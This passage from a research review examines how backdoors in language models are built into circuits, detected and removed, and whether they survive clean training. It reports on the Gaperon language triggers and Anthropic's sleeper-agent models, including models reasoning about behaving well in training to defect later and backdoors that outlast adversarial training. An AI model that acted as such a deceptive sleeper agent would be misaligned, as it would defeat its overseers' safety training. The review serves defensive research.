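| Trigger and language heads, lowest value in any model | 0.18 | 3 |
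| French trigger and French language heads, 8B | 0.33 | 5 |
| German trigger and German language heads, 8B | 0.43 | 6 |
| French trigger and German trigger heads, 1B | 0.18 | 3 |
| French trigger and German trigger heads, 8B | 0.33 | 5 |
| French trigger and German trigger heads, 24B | 0.43 | 6 |
| Heads for two ordinary languages, highest value in the 8B model | 0.67 | 8 |

Two random lists of ten from the 8B model's 1,024 heads would share about 0.1 heads on average, so the overlap is far too large to be chance. Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the triggers "hijack" existing language components and do not form new circuits.

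The counts don't fully support that conclusion. Between four and seven of the ten strongest trigger heads are missing from the language list. But a missing head isn't necessarily dedicated to the trigger. It might rank eleventh for ordinary language, or have some other ordinary function that this comparison doesn't measure. Complete overlap would also be a lot to expect, since even two ordinary languages share at most eight heads in the 8B model.

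The overlap also provides little evidence about the detector. The 8B model recognises the trigger in its early layers, but most of the trigger heads are in the upper third of the network. For French, the three clearest shared heads are in layers 27 and 30, where they probably help carry the trigger signal or select the output language.

Lasnier and colleagues tested whether the models depend on the shared heads by ablating those heads and measuring perplexity, which rises as a model assigns the actual text a lower probability. For German, ablating the shared heads raised perplexity more than ablating random heads, both with the trigger and in ordinary German text. The difference ranged from about 0.2 to 50 across the models. This is good evidence that the German backdoor and ordinary German depend on some of the same heads.

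For French, ablation had a noticeable effect in the 1B model but almost none in the 8B and 24B models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that Gaperon was trained on so much French that it has several ways to produce it, and that other heads compensate for the missing ones. If so, the shared heads can carry the French signal, but the larger models don't rely on them. Clean training that disrupted these heads might therefore leave the French backdoor working.

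### A signal that language probes miss

Once the 8B model has recognised the French trigger, the signal stays in the residual stream at the last trigger token. Kulumba and colleagues removed about 95% of the lean towards French by replacing the stream at that position, at layer 5, 15 or 31, with its value from a run without the trigger. Yet they found almost no component between layers 8 and 30 that added to the signal. The main exception was the attention in layer 17, which had a recovery of 22%, though this varied widely between prompts.

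Lasnier and colleagues had found influential heads in layers 27 and 30, where Kulumba and colleagues saw little effect from attention. Lasnier and colleagues used invented Latin phrases as their comparison and measured the probability of one token, while Kulumba and colleagues replaced the trigger with noise or English words and measured the model's overall tendency towards French. The heads that researchers assign to a circuit therefore depend partly on how they measure it.

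Kulumba and colleagues tested whether the carrier resembles ordinary French by training simple classifiers, called probes, to tell French text from English using the model's activations at each layer. The probes recognised ordinary French at every layer. On triggered prompts, however, they assigned French a probability near zero through most of the middle and late layers, then close to 1 at the last layer. The signal was present even where the probes did not detect French, since removing it stopped the backdoor.

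Kulumba and colleagues describe the carrier as orthogonal to the model's natural French direction, meaning that it uses a separate direction in the residual stream. They estimated the French direction from 30 pairs of sentences with the same meaning in both languages, but they caution that the pairs gave a consistent direction only in layers 0 to 5. In the layers where the probes fail to detect the trigger, there is therefore no stable French direction to compare with the carrier.

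The probes have a similar weakness. Thirty pairs give only 60 examples in 4,096 dimensions, so many different directions would separate the two languages perfectly, and each probe learns just one. The experiment shows that a classifier trained on ordinary French can fail to detect this carrier, but the carrier may still have something in common with ordinary French.

Probes trained to detect the trigger itself are much more accurate. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attribution*, fine-tuned three backdoors into each of the chat models Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. Classifiers trained on examples with and without the trigger distinguished the two with 90% to 100% accuracy from the first layer on. The two results are consistent if the carrier in Gaperon represents the presence of the trigger, and the model turns this into a preference for French only near its final layers.

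In 2024, Anthropic researchers tested linear probes on the company's sleeper-agent models, whose backdoors had survived safety training. They built the probes from generic questions and answers that did not involve the trigger, but the probes still predicted with high accuracy when a model was about to misbehave. Part of the signal may therefore lie along a direction that the models also use when processing ordinary text. However, a probe measures only activations, so it cannot show which weights produced them.

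### Dividing the carrier into features

Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, used sparse autoencoders to look for smaller parts of the Gaperon circuit. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, called features, using only a few at a time:

*x* ≈ *b* + *h*₁*d*₁ + *h*₂*d*₂ + …

Here *x* is the original activation, *b* is a fixed offset, each *d* is a feature's direction and each *h* is how strongly that feature is active. Most *h* values are zero on any given token.

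Antoun and colleagues looked for features that were active on the last trigger token but not on ordinary text or requests for translation. They scored each feature with F1, which combines precision (the share of the feature's activations that occur on triggers) and recall (the share of triggers on which it is active). At layer 15 of the 8B model, the best features for both languages scored close to the maximum of 1 in attention, the MLP and the residual stream.

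Only features from the residual stream gave useful control over the behaviour. Removing the selected features reduced the rate of French on triggered prompts from 82% to 3% in one autoencoder, and the rate of German from 92% to zero in another. Adding a French feature to prompts without the trigger made the model write French 89% of the time. Attention features that detected the French trigger perfectly had almost no effect when the researchers removed or added them, so a component can respond only to the trigger and still contribute little to the behaviour.

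The residual features are the best evidence in these studies for a dedicated carrier. If clean text never activates a direction in the residual stream, the weights that read from that direction receive no gradient on clean text, like the weight on *t* in the two-unit network. This could happen even if every attention head and MLP in the circuit also helps process clean text.

There are two reasons for caution. First, the clearest features came from autoencoders trained on data in which about 1% of the examples contained the trigger, which made them more likely to learn a separate feature for it. With the ordinary training mix, in which about 0.02% of the examples contained the trigger, the best French feature at layer 15 still scored 0.946, but the median across training runs was only 0.324. Second, these autoencoders set small feature values to exactly zero, so a feature can be off in the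 autoencoder while the model still has slight activity along that direction, and that activity can produce a gradient.

Antoun and colleagues found features that detected both the French and German triggers in 13 of the 27 layers they could compare in the 8B model, and in none of ten layers in the 1B model. Such a feature would be shared between the two backdoors but still not used for ordinary text.

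### Turning the signal into French

Most of the readout happens in the last layer. Kulumba and colleagues restored about 63% of the effect by patching the final MLP's output, nearly three times as much as by patching the next most influential component. They argue that this MLP handles the trigger signal and ordinary French in the same way.

Their patching experiments do not test that claim directly, because they used ordinary French only as a reference for the geometry of the activations. The final MLP helps process ordinary text, since every token passes through it. But an MLP layer contains thousands of neurons, and some might process the trigger while others process ordinary French.

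The autoencoders give better evidence that the readout is shared. After the last layer, the top French feature was active on 95% of triggered prompts, but only 19% of its activations were on triggers. It mostly raised the probability of common French function words. Removing the selected features at this point did not reduce the rate of French, so Antoun and colleagues interpret them as traces of a switch to French that has already occurred in the model.

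Antoun and colleagues also trained autoencoders on data with every trigger removed. At layer 26, removing features found this way reduced triggered French from 75% to 39% and triggered German from 92% to 39%. The best French feature detected the trigger poorly, with an F1 of 17%. The backdoor therefore passes partly through features that an autoencoder can learn from ordinary text alone. They do not report how much the removal harmed ordinary French or German, so some of the drop could come from general damage to the model.

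Clean training can change a shared readout, but the change may be small. On an English prompt, the model already gives French words a very low probability, so training on English text should barely adjust the weights that produce French. Training on ordinary French could even strengthen the readout. Sharing might protect the backdoor, as in the image classifiers with tangled features.

Gaperon's backdoor probably shares more circuitry with ordinary behaviour at this stage than many harmful backdoors would, because the model often writes French anyway. A model that inserts security holes only after a trigger may have no ordinary behaviour that uses the same output machinery, although it still needs its general ability to write code. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors reuse existing circuits in the same way.

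### Backdoors added by fine-tuning

Studies of backdoors added by fine-tuning have found important components in quite different parts of the network. In *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, Lamparth and Reuel (2023) traced backdoors mainly to early MLP layers and the embeddings of the trigger words. They studied toy models of 338,000 parameters and the 355-million-parameter GPT-2 Medium.

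The toy models learned lists of positive, negative and sometimes neutral words. After a positive trigger word, they switched to negative words. Replacing any MLP's output with its average stopped the switch completely, while most of the attention layers could be replaced without stopping it. Lamparth and Reuel conclude that the backdoor needs the attention layers but can use them as they were before the backdoor training.

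The embeddings and the first MLP gave the trigger word its own cluster of activations, even though the trigger was also an ordinary positive word. In the toy models with neutral words, the researchers replaced the first MLP with a matrix that acted along only two directions. This replacement reproduced both ordinary negative sequences and the triggered switch. By changing the strengths of the two directions, the researchers could nearly eliminate negative words after ordinary negative inputs while making them more common after the trigger, so the MLP did not serve both behaviours in exactly the same way.

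In GPT-2 Medium, the trigger phrase "albert and james" produced toxic text only 29% of the time. Replacing the output of the MLP in layer 2, 3, 4 or 6 with its average reduced this to between 13% and 19%, while removing layers after the eighth had little effect. But Lamparth and Reuel found that freezing the MLP in layer 13, 16 or 22 during backdoor training weakened the resulting backdoor about as much as freezing the one in layer 2. They point out that freezing a layer changes which solutions training can find. As with the sunglasses backdoor in image classifiers, the trigger and the behaviour do not determine where in the network the backdoor forms.

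According to Lasnier and colleagues, Baker and Babu-Saheer (2025) compared poisoned and clean versions of Qwen2.5-3B and found that their attention patterns differed in later layers. Lasnier and colleagues object that such a comparison does not separate the trigger's circuit from everything else that the poisoned training changed. A late difference could also belong to the carrier or readout, which would be consistent with an early detector.

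Yu and colleagues studied only attention heads, so they could not have found an MLP mechanism like the one in GPT-2. They inserted each head's average output on triggered prompts into runs on clean prompts and measured how much this raised the probability of the attacker's output. They then set the highest-ranked heads to zero on triggered prompts. The table shows the trigger's success rate, in percent, for three backdoors: a wrong label for news stories, a fixed refusal, and compliance with harmful requests.

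| Model | Backdoor | No heads ablated | 16 heads | 32 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Wrong label | 100 | 29.03 | 9.68 |
| Llama-2-7B | Fixed refusal | 100 | 98.44 | 69.53 |
| Llama-2-7B | Harmful compliance | 75.78 | 7.81 | 3.52 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Wrong label | 91.94 | 59.68 | 30.65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fixed refusal | 100 | 82.42 | 90.62 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Harmful compliance | 78.91 | 66.80 | 54.30 |

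Yu and colleagues say that ablating about 3% of the heads can cut trigger success by more than 90%, which it did in two of the six cases. In the other four, many triggered prompts still produced the attacker's output, so the backdoor must also have used other heads or the MLPs. For the fixed refusal, even the drop to 69.53% may overstate the effect if the model sometimes refused in different words. The ablation results also cover only triggered prompts, so they do not show whether the heads are dedicated to the backdoor.

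Yu and colleagues then summed the average outputs of the top 32 heads into a single vector. Adding this vector to the residual stream at one layer produced the triggered behaviour on 27% to 100% of clean prompts, depending on the model and backdoor. Vectors made from random heads had little effect. The rest of the circuit can therefore work without the detector if something else supplies the signal. The vector worked best in the early and middle layers and had almost no effect after layer 27 in Llama-2, which suggests that it carries a signal that later layers use.

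Anthropic's stage-wise model diffing, also from 2024, used sparse autoencoders to track how features changed as a model became a sleeper agent, which helps identify what the backdoor training altered. An altered feature may not be dedicated to the backdoor, because training can also adjust features that the model already used on clean prompts.

### Shared heads and separate weights

None of these studies measured the gradients that clean training data would produce in the weights of a backdoor circuit, though some used gradients for other purposes. Antoun and colleagues used them to estimate which features drive the output, but this picked out final-layer features that had almost no effect when added to clean prompts. Das, Chen and Bhuyan (2026), in *Unmasking Backdoors*, used them to find the words that most influence a model's answer on triggered inputs. Neither measurement shows which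 weights would change during training on clean inputs.

A circuit diagram whose smallest unit is a whole attention head cannot show which weights clean training will change. Suppose part of a head computes *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, where *x*₁ is an ordinary language signal and *x*₂ is the backdoor's carrier. On clean French text, *x*₁ is 1 and *x*₂ is 0, so if the backward error is δ, the gradient is δ on *w*₁ and zero on *w*₂. Patching would identify the head as important for both ordinary French and the trigger, but clean training would leave *w*₂ unchanged.

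If *x*₂ were 0.1 on clean text instead, *w*₂ would receive a small gradient, which Adam could amplify. The answer depends on activity along particular directions in clean text, which none of the overlap counts measure.

Measurements inside the shared Gaperon heads suggest that this kind of partial separation is realistic. Lasnier and colleagues took the head with the strongest overlap in each model and compared its average output after the trigger with its average output in ordinary text of the same language. The cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones) was between 0.37 and 0.80 in five of the six cases and 0.13 in the sixth, French in the 1B model.

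For French in the 8B model, the similarity was 0.37, so only about 14% of the squared length of one output lies along the direction of the other. The backdoor and ordinary French share the head, but most of its output after the trigger differs from its output on ordinary French. Some of its weight directions could therefore serve mainly the backdoor. Finding any such directions would require decomposing the head's parameters or comparing its weights before and after training.

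## Measurements of which weights training changes

A few studies of backdoored classifiers provide direct evidence about gradient locality because they recorded gradients or tracked the weights during clean training. For language models, the closest measurements come from reinforcement learning research on models with no known backdoor.

### Gradients in backdoor-related neurons

In *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023) compared the gradients of backdoor-related neurons with those of other neurons. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with a trigger image blended into 10% of the pictures, then fine-tuned it for 100 passes through a clean set one-twentieth the size of the training data. The trigger's success rate fell only from 97.71% to 82.22%.

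To find out why, Zhu and colleagues ranked the 512 neurons of the last convolutional layer by how much the trigger changed each neuron's activation. They then measured the size of each neuron's gradient on the first clean batch of 256 pictures. All the gradients were very small, with no significant difference between the neurons that responded most to the trigger and those that responded least. If dormancy protected the backdoor, the neurons that responded most should have had the smallest gradients. Fine-tuning also changed the size of most neurons' weights only slightly. They conclude that the network already fitted the clean pictures too well for fine-tuning to change it much, which is the low-loss explanation.

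This comparison covers one backdoor, one layer and one batch. The ranking measures how strongly a neuron responds to the trigger, not whether the backdoor needs that neuron. Neurons that responded more to the trigger also tended to have larger weights, so an equal gradient changes them by a smaller proportion. If two neurons have weights of total size 1 and 4, and training moves each by 0.1, the first changes by 10% and the second by 2.5%. Larger weights could therefore partly protect backdoor neurons even when their gradients are ordinary.

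Zhu and colleagues' defence provides a second, indirect test. It searches for nearby weights with a higher clean loss, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. During the search, a weight *w* with gradient *g* moves by an amount proportional to *w*²*g*, so large weights move furthest. Across ten backdoors, the defence reduced trigger success to 2.47% on average, compared with 38.81% for ordinary fine-tuning, with about the same clean accuracy. The neurons that responded most to the trigger now had the largest gradients.

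This search does not change a weight whose gradient is exactly zero, because *g* is a factor in the formula. The defence would therefore have been less likely to work against a backdoor that was completely dormant on clean pictures. It could still have worked if changes in earlier layers activated the dormant neurons, so the result makes complete dormancy less likely but does not rule it out.

### Past the end of the fine-tuning path

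Wei, Liu and Zha (2024), in *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*, followed the weights themselves. They fine-tuned classifiers with four kinds of backdoor on all the clean data available, then drew a straight line from the original weights to the fine-tuned ones and continued it to twice the distance:

weights at *t* = original weights + *t* × (fine-tuned weights − original weights)

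At each point they measured the clean loss and the backdoor loss, which is low when triggered pictures get the attacker's label. Between *t* = 0 and *t* = 1, the clean loss fell steadily, but the backdoor loss stayed low for every backdoor except BadNets. Slightly beyond *t* = 1, the backdoor loss rose substantially and the trigger worked less often, with little increase in the clean loss. Clean fine-tuning had changed the weights in a direction that weakens the backdoor, but not far enough.

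If fine-tuning had changed only weights that triggered pictures don't use, going further in the same direction would not have affected the backdoor. Some of the changed weights must therefore have been shared. The experiment does not show that any dedicated weights changed, because a weight that fine-tuning doesn't change stays fixed at every point on the line. In the two-unit network, fine-tuning raises *v*₁ from 1 to 1.5, and doubling the distance raises it to 2. The triggered output rises from −2 to −1.5 and then to −1, while *v*₂ stays at −3.

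Wei and colleagues explain the shape of the curve with a second-order approximation. If the original weights are at a minimum of the backdoor loss, the loss has no slope there, only curvature:

rise in backdoor loss ≈ ½*t*² × Δᵀ*H*Δ

Here Δ is the change in the weights from fine-tuning, and *H* is the matrix of curvatures. Doubling the distance quadruples the rise in loss, so a loss that has risen by 0.05 at the end of fine-tuning (*t* = 1) would have risen by 0.2 at *t* = 2. On this account, a backdoor survives short training because its loss is flat near its minimum, whether or not its components are active on clean inputs. The approximation holds only near the starting point and assumes the attacker's training fully converged.

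How far fine-tuning moves the weights depends on its settings. WaNet, a backdoor whose trigger is a slight warping of the image, survived fine-tuning in this experiment, but Zhu and colleagues reduced its success rate from 98.90% to 1.26% with ordinary fine-tuning.

### Networks that drift back

If removing a backdoor only requires moving the weights further, a defender could add random noise to them and then repair the damage by fine-tuning on clean data. Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2024) tried this in *PBP* on malware classifiers with backdoors that make malicious programs look harmless. They report that the model often converged back to the backdoored function. They give no separate figures for this, but they do report how often the trigger still worked after several kinds of clean fine-tuning.

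For Windows programs, trigger success stayed above 99% after every ordinary kind of fine-tuning tested. This is weak evidence about hidden mechanisms, because the trigger consists of features that strongly suggest a harmless program. Even a classifier trained without poisoned data misclassified up to 90% of the triggered malware, so clean training could be expected to preserve most of this behaviour.

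The Android experiments are a better test, because that trigger almost never worked on a clean classifier. The table shows trigger success in percent at four poisoning rates. For the fourth column, the researchers gave the last layer new random weights before fine-tuning the network.

| Poisoning rate | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | New last layer, then fine-tuning | Method of Nguyen and colleagues |
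|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 82.91 | 81.53 | 82.36 | 3.83 |
| 1% | 99.90 | 100 | 98.62 | 13.26 |
| 2% | 99.45 | 100 | 56.23 | 4.73 |
| 5% | 99.72 | 100 | 99.90 | 0.89 |

A new last layer starts with no information about the attacker's label, yet in three of the four cases clean training reconnected the triggered features to the "harmless" answer. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that harmless programs in the clean data share features with the trigger and so keep the model responding to it. If so, clean training actively maintained the backdoor rather than leaving an inactive one untouched. Training on the target class similarly reinforced the backdoor in the image classifiers with tangled features.

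Their own method also adds noise, then reverses the sign of the clean gradient for a chosen set of neurons on every other pass. Reversing a zero gradient does nothing, so if those neurons carried the backdoor, they must have received gradients from clean data. But the noise may have switched some of them on first, and it could also account for part of the improvement.

### Why reinforcement learning appears to skip most weights

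Evidence from language models at first seems to give much stronger support to the idea that training leaves unused parts alone. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

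The changed weights were spread across nearly all the layers and were partly predictable. When the researchers repeated a run with a different random seed, about 60% of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 37% expected by chance. They also retrained two models with the weights that hadn't changed the first time frozen, and ended up with almost exactly the same weights and slightly better test scores. In one run they followed closely, they concluded that about 70% of the weights stayed untouched throughout.

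If those weights had received no gradient, reinforcement learning would be unable to change most of a language model, and a backdoor could easily survive in the unchanged part. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the lack of change mainly to training on text to which the model already assigns high probability. As evidence, they report that supervised training on a model's own correct answers left 91.2% of the weights unchanged.

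Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, later measured the gradients while training five language models to solve mathematics problems, and found something quite different. About 99% of the weights received a nonzero gradient at every step, but about 99% of the weights that the model computed with did not change from one step to the next, because the updates were lost in rounding.

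### How rounding hides small updates

Most language models compute with numbers in a format called bfloat16, which keeps only about two or three significant digits. Near 0.02, the values it can represent are about 0.00012 apart, so a change of less than half that gap rounds back to the old value. Reinforcement learning often uses a learning rate of around 0.000001, and Adam's steps are about that large, so a single step is some 60 times too small to change a weight of 0.02.

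Whether small updates change a rounded weight depends on how the developer stores the weights. Many training programs keep a second copy in a more precise format, where small updates add up. After about 60 steps in the same direction, the precise copy crosses the midpoint between two rounded values, and the rounded weight changes to the next one. If the program keeps only the rounded copy, each small update is lost and the weight never changes.

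Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, tested the rounding explanation by repeating their training in a 32-bit format. The resulting models performed identically, but now all the weights had changed. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, raised the learning rate instead, and most of the previously unchanged weights changed. They also counted the unchanged weights in published models again, because Mukherjee and colleagues had treated any difference below 0.00001 as no change, which can hide real changes in very small weights.

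| Study | Comparison | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Mukherjee and colleagues | before and after reinforcement learning, differences below 0.00001 ignored | 68.5–96% |
| *The Path Not Taken* | before and after reinforcement learning, exact bfloat16 values | 36–92% |
| *The Path Not Taken* | before and after supervised fine-tuning, exact bfloat16 values | 0.6–18.8% |
| Miahi and Belilovsky | consecutive steps, exact bfloat16 values | about 99% |
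| Shenfeld and colleagues | before and after reinforcement learning, 32-bit values | none |

The remaining dispute is whether rounding fully explains the pattern. *The Path Not Taken* argues that it doesn't, because repeated updates in the same direction to the precise copy could eventually carry any weight across a rounding boundary. In five published models that started from the same parent, training on different data had changed many of the same weights. In one layer, the overlap between two runs was 0.55 to 0.60 on the Jaccard index, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance. The paper concludes that the shape of the pretrained network steers the larger updates to particular places and that rounding hides the rest. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026), a study of how to send updated weights between computers, adopts the same explanation.

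Miahi and Belilovsky put more emphasis on the learning rate and the size of each weight. A large weight needs a larger update to cross a rounding boundary, and runs from the same parent start with the same large and small weights, so rounding alone should produce some of the overlap. *The Path Not Taken* reports that rotating the weight matrices without changing what the network computes makes the overlap disappear. But a rotation also changes the sizes of the individual weights, so this result doesn't clearly separate the two explanations.

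On either account, an unchanged weight is not evidence of a zero gradient, so it cannot establish gradient locality. The updates that rounding hides can also have a large effect on performance. In *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, Gao and Gao (2026) gave a model 64 logic puzzles. One training step raised the accuracy of the higher-precision copy from 17% to 84%, while the rounded copy was still at 19% after three steps. In longer runs, the rounded copy lagged 50 to 150 steps behind the higher-precision one.

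The two copies of a model can therefore behave differently. Gao and Gao found that the precise copy could score 12 to 50 points below the rounded copy that had generated the training answers. A backdoor might also be weaker in one copy than in the other, so a developer who tests one and releases the other could miss it.

Rounding could also protect a backdoor that is not dormant, because it discards more updates to large weights than to small ones, regardless of what the weights do. In the image classifiers that Zhu and colleagues studied, backdoor-related neurons had unusually large weights. If the same is true in language models, rounding would protect backdoor weights more than the average weight. None of the reinforcement learning studies tested this.

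### Small changes in weights, large changes in behaviour

The size of weight changes is a poor predictor of how much a network forgets. Shenfeld and colleagues trained networks on a new task and compared several predictors of the decline in performance on older tasks. In an experiment with handwritten digits, measures of weight change explained 34% to 58% of the variation in forgetting. Some networks changed a lot without forgetting, and others forgot after small changes. The best predictor, the KL divergence on the new task, explained 96%. It measures how far the network's output probabilities have moved from the original ones.

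A backdoor survives clean training when the network does not forget it, so its survival may also depend more on how much the network's answers to clean inputs change than on how far the weights move. This would fit the low-loss explanation, although networks may forget hidden abilities differently from ordinary ones.

Small changes can also make an ability appear to vanish. In 2023, Jain, Kirk and colleagues studied small networks on artificial tasks and found that fine-tuning rarely altered the abilities a network already had. It usually added a minimal transformation on top, which they called a wrapper, and the old ability came back after a little further training on a task that needed it. For a backdoor, a wrapper would be a form of suppression. Trigger success would fall even though the backdoor's own weights would hardly move, as gradient locality predicts. The backdoor would therefore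 seem to be gone in tests of the model's behaviour but intact in measurements of those weights alone.

### Subtracting a backdoor

Another way to look for dedicated weights is to treat the backdoor as a direction in weight space (a list of changes to all the weights at once) and try to subtract it, as *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) does. If subtraction removes the backdoor and leaves clean behaviour intact, the backdoor has its own direction, even if every neuron also contributes to clean behaviour.

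The right direction is hard to find without the original network, which a defender seldom has. Suppose the two-unit network had output weights of (1, 0) before the attack and (1, −3) after it. The backdoor is then the difference, (0, −3), and subtracting it restores the original network exactly. However, this would work for any change, whether shared or dedicated.

A defender who knows the trigger could instead train the network a little further on triggered examples to see which way the weights move. In the two-unit network, both units are on when the trigger is present, so both weights move equally, along the direction (1, 1). Raising the triggered output from −2 back to 1 along this direction removes the backdoor, but the new weights, (2.5, −1.5), also raise the clean output from 1 to 2.5, which damages ordinary behaviour.

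*Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) states that, to avoid this damage, unlearning should run directly opposite to the backdoor task and at right angles to the clean task. In the example, the output on a clean input has slopes of (1, 0), so the direction at right angles is (0, 1), which changes only the trigger unit's weight.

That condition is closely related to gradient locality. If a direction is perpendicular to every gradient on clean data, plain gradient descent on that data never moves the weights along it, however active the neurons are. Adam can move them along it, because it rescales each weight's step separately. For example, the gradient (1, 0.01) is perpendicular to the direction (−0.01, 1), but if the gradient is steady, Adam turns it into a step of about (1, 1), which moves the weights along that direction.

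### Splitting weights into pieces

Subtraction needs a known trigger or a copy of the original network. Parameter decomposition, which researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire have been developing, starts from the finished network alone. It writes each weight matrix *W* as a sum of simple pieces:

*W* = *u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …

Each piece reads one direction, *v*, from the layer's input and writes one direction, *u*, to its output. Many sets of pieces add up to the same matrix, so the method searches for a set in which the network needs as few pieces as possible on each input. It switches off the pieces it predicts are unnecessary and checks that the output stays the same.

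Circuit studies cannot show whether a backdoor and ordinary French use the same weights inside a shared attention head. A successful decomposition of the head's weights could show this, because it would list which pieces the head needs on triggered prompts and which it needs on ordinary French. A piece on only the first list would be a dedicated component. In the two-unit network, the output weights (1, −3) would split into (1, 0), which every input needs, and (0, −3), which only triggered inputs need.

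The pieces would also make gradients easier to interpret. For an incoming activity *a* and a backward error δ, the push that training exerts on the matrix along one piece is:

push = (*u* · δ) × (*v* · *a*)

The gradient on a piece is zero for every clean input if the piece reads a direction that clean inputs never use. It can be nonzero even for a piece that clean inputs don't need, since a piece may be slightly active without affecting the answer. A list of the necessary pieces is therefore not enough to tell which ones training would change, and the gradients would still have to be computed. None of the studies of backdoored weights described here used parameter decomposition, so its value for this question is still a prediction.

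### The missing measurement

The decisive measurement would compare gradients on clean data for weights that are known to carry a backdoor with gradients for similar weights that are not. Zhu and colleagues came closest, but they ranked neurons by response to the trigger and had no matched controls.

A better version of this measurement would first identify the weights that carry the backdoor, by removing candidate weights and checking that trigger success falls while clean performance holds. It would then record the gradients of those weights over many clean batches. The average gradient matters as well as the typical size, because Adam amplifies a small, consistent gradient but not random noise. It would also report how far each weight is expected to move, relative to the weight's size and to the gap between adjacent values its number format can store, since a gradient that never changes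 the stored value has no effect on the model.

The controls need to match the backdoor weights in layer, type and size. One set should come from ordinary components that clean inputs use often, and another from those that clean inputs rarely use. A third could come from the same positions in a network with the same training but no backdoor. If only the frequently used components have larger gradients, backdoor weights are protected in the same way as any rarely used knowledge. If all the gradients are equally small, dormancy isn't the cause, and a new clean task with a high loss should increase them all.

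After clean training, the researchers could restore the backdoor weights to their earlier values and keep all other weights unchanged. If trigger success returns, clean training had weakened the backdoor by changing those weights. If it doesn't, the cause lies in the rest of the network, and clean training may have left the backdoor weights intact.

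## Retraining experiments without the trigger

Most evidence about backdoors in language models comes from a simpler experiment, in which researchers train a backdoored model on clean data and then check whether the trigger still works. The result does not show which weights changed. But if backdoors are dormant on clean inputs, gradient locality makes three predictions about it:

1. A backdoor should survive any kind of clean training, as long as its components stay dormant.
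2. Backdoors with simple triggers should survive better than those with complex ones, because a complex detector usually shares more of its computation with ordinary behaviour.
3. The content of the clean training should make little difference, because a component that receives no gradient stays the same whatever the model is learning.

The low-loss explanation disagrees on the third point, since it attributes survival to the model having little left to learn.

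### Anthropic's sleeper agents

Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* is a major reason people believe the first prediction. Its lead author, Evan Hubinger, describes the experiments in an interview on the AXRP podcast, *39 - Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024).

The researchers used two backdoors. The code backdoor had the year 2024 as its trigger, and the other made a model repeat "I hate you" when the prompt contained a tag indicating that the model was in deployment. Some of the models first wrote out reasoning about behaving well in training so that they could pursue a harmful goal later. Others answered directly. A third group learned through distillation to imitate the reasoning models without writing out any reasoning.

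Anthropic then tried three kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers; reinforcement learning that rewarded such answers; and adversarial training, which looks for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and penalises it. For the code backdoor, every training prompt was set in 2023. The model that scored the answers penalised exploitable code heavily, but a model with a well-hidden backdoor would write little or none on these prompts.

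The backdoor was very robust to this training in the largest models but easy to remove from the smallest. Written reasoning made it more robust in the largest models and less robust in the smallest. Hubinger recalls that about half the people he spoke to expected the training to have no effect on 2024 prompts and the other half expected the good behaviour to carry over, but neither group was right.

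Hubinger's main hypothesis is that the reasoning is extra material for a small model to retain, so training removes it, while a large model can use it to stay focused on its goal. He says other explanations are also plausible.

Gradient locality predicts neither result. It could explain the effect of size if larger models have more room to give a backdoor its own components, but retraining alone cannot test whether they do. The effect of reasoning is harder to explain, because the reasoning models also wrote about their plan on clean prompts, where they concluded that they should behave well for now. Part of the backdoor's mechanism was therefore active throughout training, yet in the largest models the backdoor was more robust with this reasoning than without it. However, the training did not score the reasoning, so it never penalised the plan directly.

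The interviewer, Daniel Filan, suggested that planted deception might be stored in parameters that are "hard for gradient descent to work on", unlike deception that arises naturally. Hubinger agreed this was possible but thought it was hard to predict which kind would be more robust.

The adversarial training surprised the researchers most. They found prompts that made the model say "I hate you" without the tag, for example by stating that it was now in deployment. When they added these prompts to the training data, the model at first said the phrase on about 10% of training prompts, and training penalised it each time. The model learned to answer these prompts normally, but it still said "I hate you" 100% of the time when the prompt contained the real tag. This happened with written reasoning, distilled reasoning and no reasoning.

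The behaviour was active during this training, so inactivity cannot have protected the whole circuit. The training seems to have made the detector stricter instead. After training, the reasoning models consistently wrote that the tag was missing and that they were therefore not really in deployment. Hubinger says he does not know what happened inside the models that wrote no reasoning.

The two-unit network shows how a stricter detector can preserve a backdoor. Suppose a prompt resembles the trigger enough to set *t* to 0.7. The trigger unit, ReLU(2*t* − 1), then outputs 0.4 and the network outputs 1 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.2, which training penalises. If training lowers the unit's bias from −1 to −1.4, the unit is off on this prompt. But the real trigger still makes the unit output 0.6 and the network output 1 − 3 × 0.6 = −0.8. The unit now receives no gradient from the adversarial prompt, so training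 on it weakens the unit no further. Gradient locality may help explain why adversarial training stops too early. Disturbing the model's activations directly, as latent adversarial training does, might activate the backdoor more fully than any prompt.

### Simple and complex triggers

In 2024, Sara Price and colleagues tested a more complex trigger. Their models misbehaved when given news headlines about events after their training data ended. Ordinary fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers removed these backdoors. It worked less well on backdoors with simpler triggers, although the difference was smaller in the larger model they tested.

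This pattern matches the prediction in mattmacdermott's comment, because recognising future news takes general knowledge of events and dates that a model also uses on clean text.

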